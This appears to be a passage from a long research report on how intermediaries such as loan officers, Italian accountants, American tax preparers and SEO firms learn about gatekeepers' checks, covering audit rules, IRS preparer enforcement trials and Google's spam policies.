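The evidence is strongest for adding a second reviewer and returning to fixed salaries. Neither was tested at the bank that logged repeated attempts, so it is unclear how much either would have reduced the retyping there. After-the-fact checks look weaker, since that bank already inspected the documents behind a random sample of its loans, and the American bank withheld the bonus from officers if reviewers found fault with more than 5% of their approvals. Berg and colleagues recommend that banks either remove the skewed incentives or build reliable ways to detect false entries, but they did not test a detection system.

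The number of attempts is an obvious signal for such a system because it predicted defaults in hindsight, but it may have done so only because officers didn't know anyone was counting. If a bank announced that it would inspect every loan with more than two attempts, officers could work out on paper which figures would pass, or ask a colleague. A simple count could also miss the most skilled manipulators, who may need fewer tries. Officers would find it harder to evade a check that compared the first entries with the last and required proof whenever the reported debt fell.

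Limiting the number of attempts is also untested. A strict limit would penalize officers who mistyped something, unless someone else could approve corrections. The limit would slow officers' learning but not stop it, because the average officer in the study handled 43 applications.

A bank could instead take data entry away from people who earn money from the sale. No one tested this directly either, but edits left the other four scores almost unchanged, which suggests it would help. The bank could get debt and income figures from its own records, a credit bureau or a clerk on a fixed salary. The customer could still leave out a debt that none of these sources had on record.

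Officers sometimes have good reasons to disagree with a model, and a bank could let them say so openly. In *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions*, Steffen, Puri and Rocholl (2012) found no evidence that loans approved at an officer's discretion performed differently from other loans. An officer who can argue for a customer has less need to delete a debt from the application, although officers paid by loan volume would probably make biased arguments too.

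## Italian accountants and an undisclosed audit rule

The loan officers learned within minutes whether a new figure had worked, but an accountant who files a tax return usually hears nothing, and any audit comes years later. Italy is a good place to study what intermediaries learn from such slow feedback because almost every small business there files through an accountant, and the tax agency gave researchers records linking each return to the accountant who filed it.

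### A published estimate and an unpublished choice

In 1998 Italy began estimating what each small business ought to be producing, under a scheme called *studi di settore* (sector studies). Santoro and Fiorio (2011), in *Taxpayer Behavior When Audit Rules Are Known*, explain how it worked. The agency collected details such as premises, staff numbers and the cost of inputs, and grouped similar firms within each line of business. For each group it picked the inputs that best explained reported output and gave each one a weight. A firm's expected output was the weighted sum of the inputs it reported:

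$$\text{expected output} = \sum_j B_j X_j$$

Here X_j is the firm's figure for input j, and B_j is the agency's weight for that input. Suppose a workshop reports 40,000 euros of materials and 20,000 euros of wages, and the weights are 1.2 and 1.6. Its expected output is 48,000 + 32,000 = 80,000 euros.

Tax authorities commonly hide such estimates, but Italy announced them before taxpayers filled in their returns, as Pulina notes in a thesis on taxation. The agency also marked a return "congruent" if the reported income reached the estimated minimum, and "coherent" if the firm's other business indicators fell within the normal range for its type.

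These marks played only a small part in determining which returns were audited. Santoro and Fiorio describe firms that reached their threshold as safe from audits of their output, but DiGregorio and Paradisi (2022), who studied the same scheme, call the exemption partial. In *Tax Professionals*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2019) found that between 2009 and 2015 a congruent return was only 3% less likely than average to be audited, a coherent return 9% less likely, and a return with both marks 12% less likely.

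The agency did not publish the rest of its selection rule or give the researchers its exact algorithm. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2020) tried to predict audits from 158 recorded variables in *Tax Professionals and Tax Evasion*, a revised version of the study. Their model scored 0.056 on a scale where 0 means the variables are no help and 1 means perfect prediction. Letting a computer choose from 273 variables did little better, so even someone with the agency's own data could barely predict which returns it would pick.

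### One audit in 59 years

In the 2019 study, the agency audited about 1.7% of returns. At that rate, a taxpayer who files once a year can expect one audit in about 59 years, and has a 92% chance of going five years without one. An accountant with 200 such clients files 1,000 returns in five years and can expect about 17 audits.

Seventeen audits are enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 0.8 percentage points either way, but they provide much less information about what triggers an audit. If half the clients face twice the risk of the other half, the 17 audits should split about 11 to 6, but chance will hide or reverse the difference about one time in ten. A gap as small as the 12% for returns with both marks would be undetectable.

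Most accountants see far fewer audits. The average one had 31 sole proprietors as clients, plus companies and other individuals, and saw a sole proprietor audited about once every two years. Nearly half of accountants saw none in a given year. Audits also came late, because the agency had five years to examine a return. The average audited return was 3.9 years old, so an accountant who tried something new might wait four years for the first sign of trouble.

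### Evasion runs in practices

The 2019 study covers 2.5 million sole proprietors in seven regions and their incomes from 2007 to 2013. The 2020 version covers all 4.7 million in Italy. About 97% of them used an accountant, whose code appears on the return. Battaglini and colleagues measured evasion as the share of income that an audit found unreported, then compared each audited taxpayer with the same accountant's other audited clients.

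Taxpayers evaded more when their accountants' other clients evaded more. In the 2020 version, a one-standard-deviation rise in the other clients' average evasion is associated with 2.7 points more evasion, about 8% of the mean. The 2019 draft reported 8.7 points. The association holds after controls for line of business, size and municipality.

The link might reflect something that all accountants in an area have in common. To test this, Battaglini and colleagues replaced each taxpayer's accountant with a random one from the same province who had clients in the same line of business. They ran this placebo test 1,000 times and found a significant link in only 0.4% of the runs. When they matched on practice size instead, they found one in 2.3%. Chance alone would produce significant links at about these rates or higher.

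The agency's choice of whom to audit could also create a false pattern, since nobody knows how much the unaudited taxpayers hid. The 2020 version therefore leaves out the 3% of audits done by the financial police, who act on what they learn in the field. The revenue agency chose the rest using recorded data. After adjustment for those data, its audits were no more common in places and trades that had higher incomes or more evasion the following year, so the remaining variation in who was audited looks close to random.

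### Choosing a lenient accountant

Evasion could cluster among an accountant's clients because people who want to hide income look for an accountant who will let them. In Italy accountants are not liable for their clients' evasion, so they risk little by allowing it. Accountants could also pass on what they learn from audits, so that their clients come to behave alike. Battaglini and colleagues found evidence for both explanations.

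To test sorting, the researchers followed taxpayers who changed accountants. People move for many reasons, some connected with an audit, so the cleanest cases are those whose accountant's practice closed. The 2019 draft has 90,666 such cases. Clients of accountants with high evasion tended to move to another accountant with high evasion, and the link was about twice as strong after a closure as among all movers. The 2020 version has the same result, with 350,839 forced changes. In 206,064 of them, both the old and the new accountant had audited clients, so the researchers could compare the two practices.

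The sorting is statistically clear but weak. After a closure, clients whose new practice has ten points more evasion came from an old practice with only about one point more. Part of this weakness must come from measurement, because many practices' averages rest on only a few audits. A retiring accountant may also hand clients to a colleague who works the same way, which would produce this pattern even if the clients made no choice.

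### What one client's audit does to the others

To test the second explanation, Battaglini and colleagues compared what a taxpayer reported in years after another client of the same accountant was audited with what that taxpayer reported in other years.

| Rise in reported income | 2019 draft | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Year after the taxpayer's own audit | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| Year after an audit of another client | 0.9% | 1.5% |
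| Own audit, total over three years | 16.6% | 11.9% |
| Audit of another client, total over three years | 9.7% | 2% |

The three-year totals for other clients' audits differ so much because the versions use different controls. The 2020 version also finds about 10% with the earlier method, but 2% once it controls for the characteristics of the audited returns in all three years, which the agency used to select them. The lower figure is safer, and it is still not trivial because one audit reaches about 30 other clients. At average incomes, those clients together report about 11,200 euros more over three years, compared with about 3,500 more from the audited client.

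The effect of a taxpayer's own audit faded quickly, while the smaller effect of other clients' audits lasted. Battaglini and colleagues suggest that accountants learn little from the first notice of an audit and more as they see what inspectors examine.

Clients responded most to audits of people like themselves. In the 2020 version, reported income rose by 1.3% if the audited client was in a different line of business, and by about 3.5% if at least one was in the same line. Audits of similar people nearby who used another accountant had no detectable effect, so the news probably came through the accountant rather than local gossip. Accountants don't seem to have shared the news outside their own practices, which kept most pools of information small. When the researchers paired taxpayers with a random similar accountant nearby, that accountant's audits made no difference in at least 97% of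 runs.

### Why pooling made clients more careful

In the earlier cases, cross-case knowledge helped people get past the gatekeeper. Here it made them report more. The model in the 2019 study suggests one reason. An accountant chooses how much income a client will hide according to

$$e = \alpha d\,\big(1 - (1+T)\,\hat{p}\big)$$

where p̂ is the accountant's estimate of the chance of discovery and T is the cost of discovery per euro hidden. The accountant's tolerance for evasion is d, and α is the share of the gain that the accountant takes as a fee. The estimate p̂ is a weighted average of what the accountant expected beforehand and the audits seen since. Suppose T is 1 and an audit doubles the estimate from 1.7% to 3.4%. Hidden income then falls by about 3.5%, and someone who was hiding a quarter of their income will report about 1% more, which is close to the measured effect.

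By the same formula, a year without news of an audit lowers the estimate, and clients should then report less. The study compares such years to years with audit news, so it can't show whether having an accountant raises reported income overall. That would require a comparison group without accountants, and only about 3% of taxpayers file alone.

Accountants also get less useful feedback than loan officers. A loan officer could retype a rejected application without penalty, but a tax return that fails the test leaves the client with a tax bill and a fine, and the accountant cannot resubmit it. The accountant learns that the risk of an audit is real, and perhaps which trades inspectors target, but not how much income a client could safely hide. With so little information, the easiest way to lower the risk is to report more income.

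Passing on a warning may also help accountants keep clients. In the 2020 version, a client was about 6 percentage points less likely to leave an accountant in the year after another of the accountant's clients was audited, a very large drop given that only about 7% of clients leave in a typical year. Clients may value the warning, or they may wrongly believe that another client's audit makes their own less likely.

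Higher reported income doesn't necessarily mean less evasion. Audits found hidden income for about two-thirds of the taxpayers examined, so some of the people who received a warning were probably honest and may have given up deductions they were entitled to.

The results support two competing audit strategies. Because one audit affects an accountant's whole practice, the agency could reach more people by spreading its audits across many accountants. Because evaders gather around lenient accountants, it could also concentrate on those accountants. It was already doing this to some extent: a rise of one standard deviation in the share of evaders among an accountant's audited clients made an audit about 8% more likely. The next section covers American field experiments that acted on preparers directly.

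### When taxpayers know the threshold

The published estimate gave accountants much more exact information than news of audits did. In theory, a firm that knows its threshold and is safe above it will never report more than the threshold. If the workshop in the example really sold goods worth 100,000 euros, it would report 80,000 and hide the rest.

The firm could also lower the threshold. If it left 10,000 euros of materials off its books, its expected output would drop to 68,000 euros. It would lose the deduction for those materials but could hide another 12,000 euros in sales. Santoro and Fiorio note that checks on reported inputs were very rare until at least 2006. Omitting the materials is plainly manipulation, and an accountant who knew the weights could calculate the best version without probing the system.

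Accountants' beliefs about the audit rule could also push reports up. The actual audit rate for firms below the threshold was about 4%, but Santoro and Fiorio think many firms believed it was much higher. Their model assumes that a firm reporting 90% of its threshold expects an 8 to 17% chance of an audit, and that one reporting 80% expects 17 to 33%. They base these assumptions partly on anecdotal evidence that tax consultants had spread the idea that falling short brought an "automatic" audit. If so, the consultants misinformed their clients in a way that helped the tax agency.

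Santoro and Fiorio studied data from 23,000 manufacturing firms for the 2005 tax year. Larger firms reported more relative to their thresholds, and firms that knew their audit risk was lower reported less. The tax rate and the size of the fine had no clear effect. The researchers call these results descriptive because they had no comparable group of firms outside the scheme.

A later change in the rules gives better evidence. Until 2005, small businesses that adopted stricter accounting standards faced a particularly low risk of audit, and in 2006 the government ended this privilege. Santoro (2017), in *Do small businesses respond to a change in tax audit rules*, followed 71,000 businesses from 2005 to 2008. Those most likely to see the change as increasing their risk of audit reported higher profits and turnover after it, apparently because they had been using the privilege to report less.

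Italy discloses part of its audit rule, and DiGregorio and Paradisi list Australia, Greece, Mexico, France and Israel as other countries that do so selectively. Disclosure makes sense if many firms would otherwise report far below the threshold, but it also lets the rest safely report no more than the threshold.

### Choosing audits by machine learning

The same research group later asked whether the agency could choose better which returns to audit. In *Refining public policies with machine learning* (2025), Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees, to predict how much unpaid tax an audit would find. They trained it on 161,940 audited returns, using about 250 variables, and tested it on 40,553 audited returns not used in training. It explained only 13% of the variation in unpaid tax, but it ranked returns well enough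 to be useful.

The 10% of audits with the lowest predictions accounted for only 3.1% of the evasion detected and 2.8% of the money recovered. An audit costs the agency about 1,700 euros, and the bottom 9% recovered less than that on average.

Finding better replacements is harder, because nobody knows what an audit of an unaudited return would have found. The researchers therefore used returns that the agency could have audited in the first three years of its five-year window but didn't audit until the fourth or fifth, so the actual results were available.

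| What replaces the worst 10% of early audits | Evasion detected | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Average audits | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| The most promising later audits | +39% | +29% |
| The most promising of all returns, audited or not | +83% | +65% |

The gains in the middle row are worth 175 million euros a year in detected evasion and 28 million in recovered tax. The bottom row relies on the program's predictions for returns that no one checked, and Battaglini and colleagues call it speculative. The program also shifts audits between groups of taxpayers. When each replacement had to come from the same income band as the return it replaced, the 39% gain fell to 18%.

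All these figures come from past returns, so the taxpayers who filed them could not respond to the new method. Battaglini and colleagues argue that this matters little, because taxpayers can't see the selection rule and would take a long time to learn that it had changed. If evaders did find out, they would evade less to stay off the list, so the gain would be larger than estimated. The researchers also recommend that the agency keep updating the program as behaviour changes.

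The audit numbers support their argument about speed. If the agency replaced a tenth of its audits, the accountant with 200 clients would see a change in fewer than two of the 17 audits expected over five years. By then the agency could have retrained the program.

The claim about direction is weaker. Turnover, operating costs and several kinds of reported income are among the most important variables in the predictions, and the accountant enters these figures. Someone who worked out which combinations looked suspicious could change the combination and hide just as much. A single practice probably sees too few audits to work this out, but a company whose software prepared 100,000 returns a year would see about 1,700 audits at the Italian rate, if its customers reported them.

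## American tax preparers and an agency that scores the preparer

Italy's tax agency can see which accountant filed a return, but only the client is liable for hidden income. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores preparers on the returns they file, then warns, visits or fines some of those who score badly. It also leaves a random selection of the poor scorers alone so researchers can measure the effect of the warnings.

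### One number on every return

The IRS's automated checks begin with the single return. According to Whiteford's *Tax Preparer Audits and Investigations*, a law firm's guide, the agency uses figures from employers, mortgage lenders and card companies as well as the taxpayer's own. It gives each return a "DIF" score, based on a comparison with similar returns, that estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax due. A high score doesn't automatically lead to an audit.

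Anyone paid to prepare tax returns must put a personal identification number on each one. *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, counts about 870,000 people with a number for 2025. Most preparers need no qualification, and about 519,000 of these people had none. More than 85 million individual taxpayers, or 57%, used a paid preparer in fiscal year 2024.

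A preparer's identification number belongs to the person, not the firm, so it links all the returns that one preparer signs. A single return that reports wages from a cleaning job, with no record from the employer, may be honest. If 200 returns with the same preparer's number report unmatched wages like these, the preparer is probably the reason. Like intermediaries, the IRS pools cases, and it sees far more of them.

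### What a better preparer saves

Avivi, Bilicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Tax Preparers in Individual Tax Optimization*, used nearly a billion yearly tax records from 2011 to 2020 to measure what preparers do for clients. For each return, they worked out the tax due if all the income were ordinary wages with no deductions or credits, and subtracted the tax actually paid. Dividing the result by income gives the saving z, which they split into parts:

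$$z_{it} = \alpha_i + \psi_{J(i,t)} + x_{it}'\beta + r_{it}$$

Here α_i is the part that follows client i from one preparer to the next, and ψ is the part that comes from J(i,t), the preparer client i uses in year t. x covers income, state and year, and r is the remainder. The model can separate α from ψ because some clients change preparers. If clients tend to save more after moving to a certain preparer, the model attributes the increase to that preparer.

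Comparing people's tax savings before and after they change preparers would mislead if they switched when their tax affairs were changing for other reasons. Avivi and colleagues found no trend in savings before a switch and no shift in income around it. Moving from a weak preparer to a strong one raised savings about as much as the opposite move lowered them. Even so, if people switch because they have decided to claim more, their new preparer could look better than he or she is.

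A preparer who is one standard deviation better lowers a client's effective tax rate (tax as a share of income) by 0.5 percentage points, or $500 a year for a household earning $100,000. Differences between clients matter more, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Better preparers find more savings in deductions than in credits, and they charge more. Among clients whose fees are on record, the lowest earners paid over 60% of their tax savings in fees, while the highest earners paid less than 20%.

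The measure counts every kind of saving, whether the preparer finds a deduction the client had missed, stretches a rule, or invents expenses.

### Do aggressive preparers escape notice?

The same researchers estimated how much each preparer raises or lowers a client's chance of an audit. For each extra percentage point of tax saving a preparer achieves, the client's yearly chance of an audit is about 0.2 percentage points higher. Aggressive preparers therefore attract more scrutiny, but the link explains only about 2% of the differences in audit risk between preparers.

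A preparer who is one standard deviation better would have about one more audit a year for every 1,000 clients. If each client has an income of $100,000, those 1,000 clients would together save $500,000 a year. The average preparer in the data has 63 clients a year, so would see one extra audit about every 16 years. Few preparers could detect such a small difference from their own cases, and few clients would change their behaviour because of it.

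The richest clients seem to benefit most from preparers. The IRS audits about 2% of the top 1% of earners each year, a much higher rate than for other people. These taxpayers tend to hire preparers who save the most tax and also lower the chance of an audit, by up to 0.3 percentage points. Such preparers may know which claims attract attention, or they may keep better records. Avivi and colleagues also can't tell whether aggressive preparers create doubtful claims or attract clients who want to make them.

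Random audits show preparers' effect on underreporting better than audits of returns the IRS already suspects. In *Seeking Professional Help*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2024) used about 135,000 random audits from 2006 to 2014 and found that paid preparers increased underreported income by roughly 3,900 dollars per return. To separate the preparer's influence from differences in who hires one, they used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether people hire a preparer but shouldn't otherwise affect how honestly they report.

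Volunteers who prepare returns for low-income people did no worse than people who prepared their own. Payment may therefore be part of the problem, as it was for loan officers on volume bonuses. But volunteers also have different clients, and DeBacker and colleagues offer both explanations.

Some of the errors are unintentional. In 2014, GAO investigators posed as taxpayers at 19 offices of commercial chains. Most of the preparers got the refund wrong, with errors from $52 too little to $3,718 too much. The Journal of Accountancy's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows* describes a newer test, in which preparers routinely failed to ask about the household and income details that determine eligibility for a credit.

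### From a warning letter to a fine

The IRS scores preparers mainly on refundable tax credits, which can pay out money even to people who owe no tax. The largest is the earned income tax credit for low-paid workers. According to GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2022), three such credits were worth $115 billion in fiscal year 2021, and the IRS estimated that $26 billion of it was improper. About half of the people who claim these credits use a paid preparer.

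The IRS began its Refundable Credits Return Preparer Strategy in 2012. Automated filters first flag returns that probably contain errors. The IRS then scores each preparer on the share of their credit returns that look wrong, the number of such returns and the average credit claimed. It also looks for signs such as income or business expenses that seem chosen to produce the largest credit.

The score and the preparer's history determine what the IRS does next. *Refundable Credits Program Management (RCPM) Treatments* (2026), a chapter of the agency's staff manual, lists actions for each part of the year. Letters go out before the filing season, and preparers chosen for a call get notice in December and the call in January. Some preparers are invited to a webinar instead. If a preparer's new returns keep triggering the filters, another letter or call can follow during the season. If the errors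 continue, the IRS moves on to the preparer's clients and then to visits.

| Action | What the IRS does | Preparers selected, 2019 | Estimated return per dollar spent, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Tells the preparer that earlier returns may break the rules | 17,154 | $159 |
| Warning call | Gives the same warning by phone | 2,714 | $126 |
| Client letter | Warns some of the preparer's clients (a pilot that year) | 32 | $142 |
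| Client audits | Audits some clients after paying their refunds | 2,712 | $15 |
| "Knock and talk" visit | Reviews 5 to 25 returns with the preparer, sometimes with a criminal investigator present | 227 | $68 |
| Due diligence visit | Checks the files behind 25 to 50 returns and can propose fines | 994 | $43 |

The IRS estimates these returns by counting tax protected, proposed fines and extra tax from audits. The programme's overall return fell from 48 dollars in 2017 to 12 in 2021, when the pandemic stopped in-person visits and made audits more expensive. The IRS handled that year's due diligence visits by post and phone. Client audits usually take more than 70% of the budget.

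In a due diligence visit, an IRS examiner checks whether the preparer asked the client reasonable questions, completed a checklist, recorded the calculations and kept the papers for three years. For returns filed in 2022, the fine was $545 per failure, so one failure on each of 25 returns would cost $13,625. In 2021, 99% of visits led to a proposed fine. The rule is easy to enforce because the IRS doesn't have to prove that the refund was wrong. But a dishonest preparer can keep tidy files on false claims, and finding those claims may take an audit of the client.

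Clients in those audits may have to repay, with interest, money they have already spent. In 2021 the programme audited about 27,500 clients, and only 7% of the audits ended with no change to the tax.

### Letters to preparers

The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal team that tests government programmes, ran a randomised trial of the warning letter with the IRS and reported the results in *Increasing Voluntary Tax Compliance for Return Preparers*. In December 2020 the IRS sent letters to 3,555 preparers whom it hadn't contacted in the previous three years, and none to 890 similar ones. Half the letters used the usual text, and half used a simpler one that put more weight on the consequences.

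| Preparers not contacted recently, 2021 filing season | No letter | Effect of a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with likely errors | 31.9% | −2.1 points |
| Credits claimed with likely errors, per preparer | $108,563 | −$13,104 |
| Total refunds, per preparer | $394,528 | −$36,351 |

The two versions of the letter worked equally well. The official estimate is that a few thousand letters saved 129 million dollars, calculated by multiplying the fall in refunds by 3,555.

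That estimate is probably too high. The credits that the filters flagged fell by only about $47 million in total. The trial also added up refunds by preparer, so a client who took the same false claim to another preparer would count as a saving. To address this, the IRS has developed a second method that follows clients from one preparer to another. For the whole programme, that method gave a lower estimate than the original in 2020 ($321 million against $402 million) but a higher one in 2021 ($295 million against $226 million).

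Measuring likely errors has a different weakness, because the IRS uses the same filters to choose which preparers to warn and to judge whether the warnings worked. A preparer who learns to avoid triggering the filters would seem to improve without becoming more accurate. The IRS's letter includes a paragraph on the preparer's particular problem, such as income from household work. Honest preparers need that information to correct their mistakes, but dishonest ones can use it to see which claim to drop.

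The letter had no clear effect on preparers whom the IRS had already contacted in the previous three years. Of the 2,725 in the trial, 2,176 got a letter, with further warnings during the season if their returns still looked wrong. Their refunds fell by an average of $4,625, which could easily be chance. The margin of error rules out a fall as large as the one among newly contacted preparers.

The preparers most willing to change may have done so after the first warning and dropped off the list. Others may have learned that little happens to people who ignore a letter. By 2020 a group of preparers had received several letters and seemed unlikely to respond to another, but didn't meet the IRS's criteria for stronger action. The IRS stopped writing to some of them.

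### Letters to clients

The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Increasing Voluntary Tax Compliance Through Outreach to Clients of Return Preparers* describes a second trial, which tested letters to clients. It covered 77,692 returns from 1,994 preparers with many likely errors. The IRS randomly chose preparers for the treatment group, then randomly chose some of their clients and sent them letters with a warning that their last return might contain errors and advice on choosing a preparer. This created three groups: clients who got a letter, clients who didn't but whose preparer had other clients who did, and clients of preparers outside the treatment group.

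| Following filing season | No letters to any of the preparer's clients | Letters to other clients only | Letter to this client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed preparer, filed alone or didn't file | 38.5% | 41.8% | 45.8% |
| Filed a return with likely errors | about 60.5% | 57.3% | about 53% |
| Average refund | $4,525 | $4,324 | about $4,100 |

(The published summary gives 53.1% as the error rate without letters, but its other figures imply about 60.5%.)

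This is better evidence than the first trial, because the researchers followed clients even if they changed preparers. The IRS sent letters to 20,849 clients, which cut their refunds by 426 dollars on average. Refunds also fell by 200 dollars for the 31,499 clients who got no letter but shared a preparer with someone who did. Together, these reductions came to 15.2 million dollars, of which 6.3 million came from clients who got no letter.

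The clients without letters didn't clearly become more likely to leave, so their preparers had probably become more careful. Some may have heard about the letter from another client instead. Italian accountants passed on news of audits in a similar way. Avivi and colleagues cite a field experiment on American firms by Boning, Guyton and colleagues (2020) as evidence that the effects of enforcement spread between taxpayers who share a preparer.

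Some of the 15.2 million dollars may be money that clients were entitled to. Letters made clients 7.3 percentage points more likely to change how they filed or not to file. People who didn't file accounted for about 2.7 of those points, and some of them may have given up a refund they were due.

A reworded letter told clients more directly to find another way to file. It led more of them to leave their preparers (47.5%, against 44.1% for the usual letter) but did not reduce errors any further. Tax firms and industry groups complained that it was intimidating, and GAO reports that the IRS dropped it because of those complaints and its small benefit.

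### The trials of 2025

Two newer trials, both for the 2025 filing season, address questions that these left open. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Reducing filing errors via outreach and education to tax preparers* (2025) compares four groups of preparers. The first gets nothing, the second gets an invitation to a webinar, the third gets a letter and then a call, and the fourth gets two letters. The follow-up call or letter goes only to preparers who make ten or more likely errors early in the season. The plan separates newly contacted preparers from the rest, so it could show whether a phone call reaches people who have stopped responding to letters.

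The other plan, the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Reducing filing errors via outreach to tax preparers and clients* (2025), varies the share of a preparer's clients with likely errors who get a letter from the IRS. The share is 80% for some preparers, 40% for others, and zero for others. If preparers become more careful as soon as a few clients bring in letters, the IRS could write to fewer people and get much the same result. Another group of preparers gets a call, and for some of them, 40% of the clients with likely errors also get letters. No results from either trial seem to be public yet.

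### Preparers without a number or a licence

The score depends on preparers identifying themselves. People the IRS calls ghost preparers prepare returns for money but leave off their preparer identification number, so the returns look self-prepared. The IRS uses other data to find returns that probably came from a ghost preparer, but it can't score and warn an unknown person in the usual way.

For returns filed in 2026, the fine for leaving off the preparer's identification number is 65 dollars per return, up to a total of 32,500 dollars. The 65-dollar fine is far smaller than the fine for missing one required check on a credit claim, so the programme gives a dishonest preparer a reason to stop signing. A preparer who does not sign, known as a ghost preparer, can still be prosecuted for fraud, and nobody has shown that the letters cause preparers to stop signing. This effect would be hard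 to detect in the trials, because a preparer who stops signing looks the same in the data as one who has retired.

Preparers could also try to split suspicious returns between several people's preparer numbers. In 2017 and 2018 the IRS addressed this by visiting whole networks of preparers who shared details such as a phone number. Its 183 network visits in 2017 covered 465 preparers.

The IRS has limited legal power over preparers. In 2011 it introduced rules that would have required all paid preparers to pass a test and take regular training, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that it had no authority to do so. It can fine preparers who break particular rules and ask a court to ban them, but it can't set a minimum standard for the majority who have no professional qualification. GAO has repeatedly asked Congress to grant that power. Opponents argue that licensing would force small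 preparers out of business and raise prices for clients. As of February 2026, Congress hadn't passed any of the bills that would grant it.

The programme is also small. In 2021 it selected about 13,000 preparers, down from about 24,000 a year before the pandemic. That was fewer than 2% of those with a preparer number, but the percentage understates the programme's reach because many preparers file few credit claims. Only about 122,000 filed 25 or more earned income credit returns that year, roughly ten for every preparer selected. The IRS has no finished plan for dealing with preparers across all its departments, and in June 2025 it told GAO that staff cuts and a reorganisation made it impossible to complete one.

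## Search optimisation firms, from Google rankings to chatbot answers

Search engine optimisation (SEO) firms change their clients' websites, and sometimes arrange pages elsewhere, so that the clients appear higher in search results. Unlike American tax preparers, these firms don't sign their work. When Google finds a forbidden technique, it penalises the client's site, and the firm that suggested it can use what it learned with its next client.

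### How a page ranks, and how an agency finds out

A search engine copies pages from across the web into an index. When someone types a query, it selects pages that might answer it and ranks them. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists keyword relevance, links, content quality and user engagement among the usual ranking signals. A link from another site works roughly like a recommendation. Google also generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site, so people can benefit from a site's reputation by placing their pages on it.

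Google publishes advice and a list of banned practices but not its ranking weights. Anyone can look up the search results, though, so an agency can see the effect of a change within days or weeks, while an Italian accountant may wait years to hear about an audit.

The basic tool is rank tracking, or regularly checking where each client's pages appear for the queries that matter to that client. An agency with many clients can also run tests. Suppose a page's position typically moves by about five places from one week to the next for no visible reason. An owner who rewrites one title and gains two places can't tell whether the new title helped. If an agency rewrites 100 titles across its clients' sites and compares those pages with 100 it left alone, the margin of error is about 1.4 places, so an average gain of two would stand out.

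Google classes automated rank checks made without its permission as spam. This effectively bans one kind of large-scale probing, though the reason Google gives is the load on its systems. Companies still sell rank tracking openly.

Optimisers also share results outside their firms, on blogs, in newsletters and at conferences, so a claim about Google can reach the whole trade in a day. Many of these claims are doubtful, and some of the most repeated advice about chatbots failed a large test described below.

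Search optimisation firms have to interpret each change to Google's ranking systems. In *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), Google warned that the update could take a month to roll out, and that rankings would fluctuate more than usual as different systems changed and reinforced each other. The owner of a site that lost visitors that month couldn't easily tell which change was responsible. Ivanova (2025), in *Algorithmic Labor As a Game*, describes SEO specialists as people paid to cope with this uncertainty on behalf of website owners.

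### Consultants in the grey area

Malte Ziewitz, a researcher at Cornell University, did long-term fieldwork among SEO consultants in Britain. *Rethinking Gaming*, Kozlowska's (2021) summary of the work, describes how they constantly had to judge how far they could go. Doing nothing may leave a site invisible, but doing too much risks a penalty for gaming the system. Google describes good and bad techniques but leaves the cases in between to the people it ranks. Ziewitz calls handling these cases "ethical work" and regards it as a normal part of living with a ranking, which a simple division into honest users and cheats would miss.

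Kozlowska's examples involve fine distinctions, such as whether it is acceptable to trade links but not to buy them, and whether it matters if the site belongs to a struggling small business or a big retailer. Google's current rules only partly settle the first question. They ban paying for links to gain rank and also ban "excessive" link exchanges, without saying how many is too many.

Ziewitz argues in *Interrupting Platforms* that search optimisation consultants have helped both to maintain Google Search and to subvert it, and that much of their relationship with Google centres on loopholes. An adviser who fixes a page that Google's software couldn't read helps Google as well as the client.

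Before one holiday shopping season, many irrelevant pages linked to the website of the American department store J. C. Penney. Google's ranking system counted the links as a sign of relevance and moved the store up the results. This was manipulation in the strict sense, well past the grey area, because the links improved neither the shops nor the website. The New York Times, and apparently not Google's own software, exposed the scheme in 2011. Google then pushed the site far down the results, which cut its traffic.

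### What Google bans now

Google's rules define spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its search systems. The definition now covers attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in Google Search as well as the rankings. Many of the banned practices closely resemble permitted ones.

| Subject | Banned | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Buying links that pass on ranking credit | Buying links marked as sponsored |
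| Hidden text | Text placed for search engines that people can't easily see | Tabs that fold text away, text for screen readers |
| Two versions of a page | Showing search engines something different in order to mislead | A paywalled article that Google can read in full |
| Mass production | Many pages of little value made mainly to rank, whether people or AI wrote them | Content that adds something for readers |
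| Hosted content | Outsiders' pages placed on a site mainly to use its standing | Forums, syndicated news, advertorials aimed at the site's own readers |

Google enforces the rules through automated systems and staff reviews. The automated systems look for spam constantly, and Google occasionally releases a notable improvement to them, known as a spam update. The March 2024 update could take two weeks to roll out, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2024). Staff also review some sites by hand and may impose a "manual action", which lowers pages or removes them from the results.

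Google notifies the site owner of a manual action, and the owner can ask it to reconsider. This is fairer than an unexplained fall in ranking but, like the IRS's warning letters, it also gives a dishonest adviser clearer feedback. After an automated demotion, the adviser usually has to guess what caused it.

Owners who keep breaking the rules through new subdomains or new sites can lose more of their presence in search. But all these penalties apply to sites, and the policy has no equivalent of the IRS's preparer score, so an agency whose client loses its ranking can still use what it learned.

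### Borrowed reputations and the European Commission

Google's rule on hosted content, introduced in March 2024, has caused the most trouble. It targets what the trade calls parasite SEO, in which a company places a page on a trusted site to benefit from that site's standing. Google's example is a medical site with a page about the best casinos.

Publishers said the enforcement caught the wrong people. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* explains that sponsored sections and reviews that earn a commission are ordinary income for newspapers, and a manual action could remove such a section from search almost overnight. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. The legal question, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam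 policy* (2025), was whether Google was offering publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions. Google said the rule was needed to fight spam.

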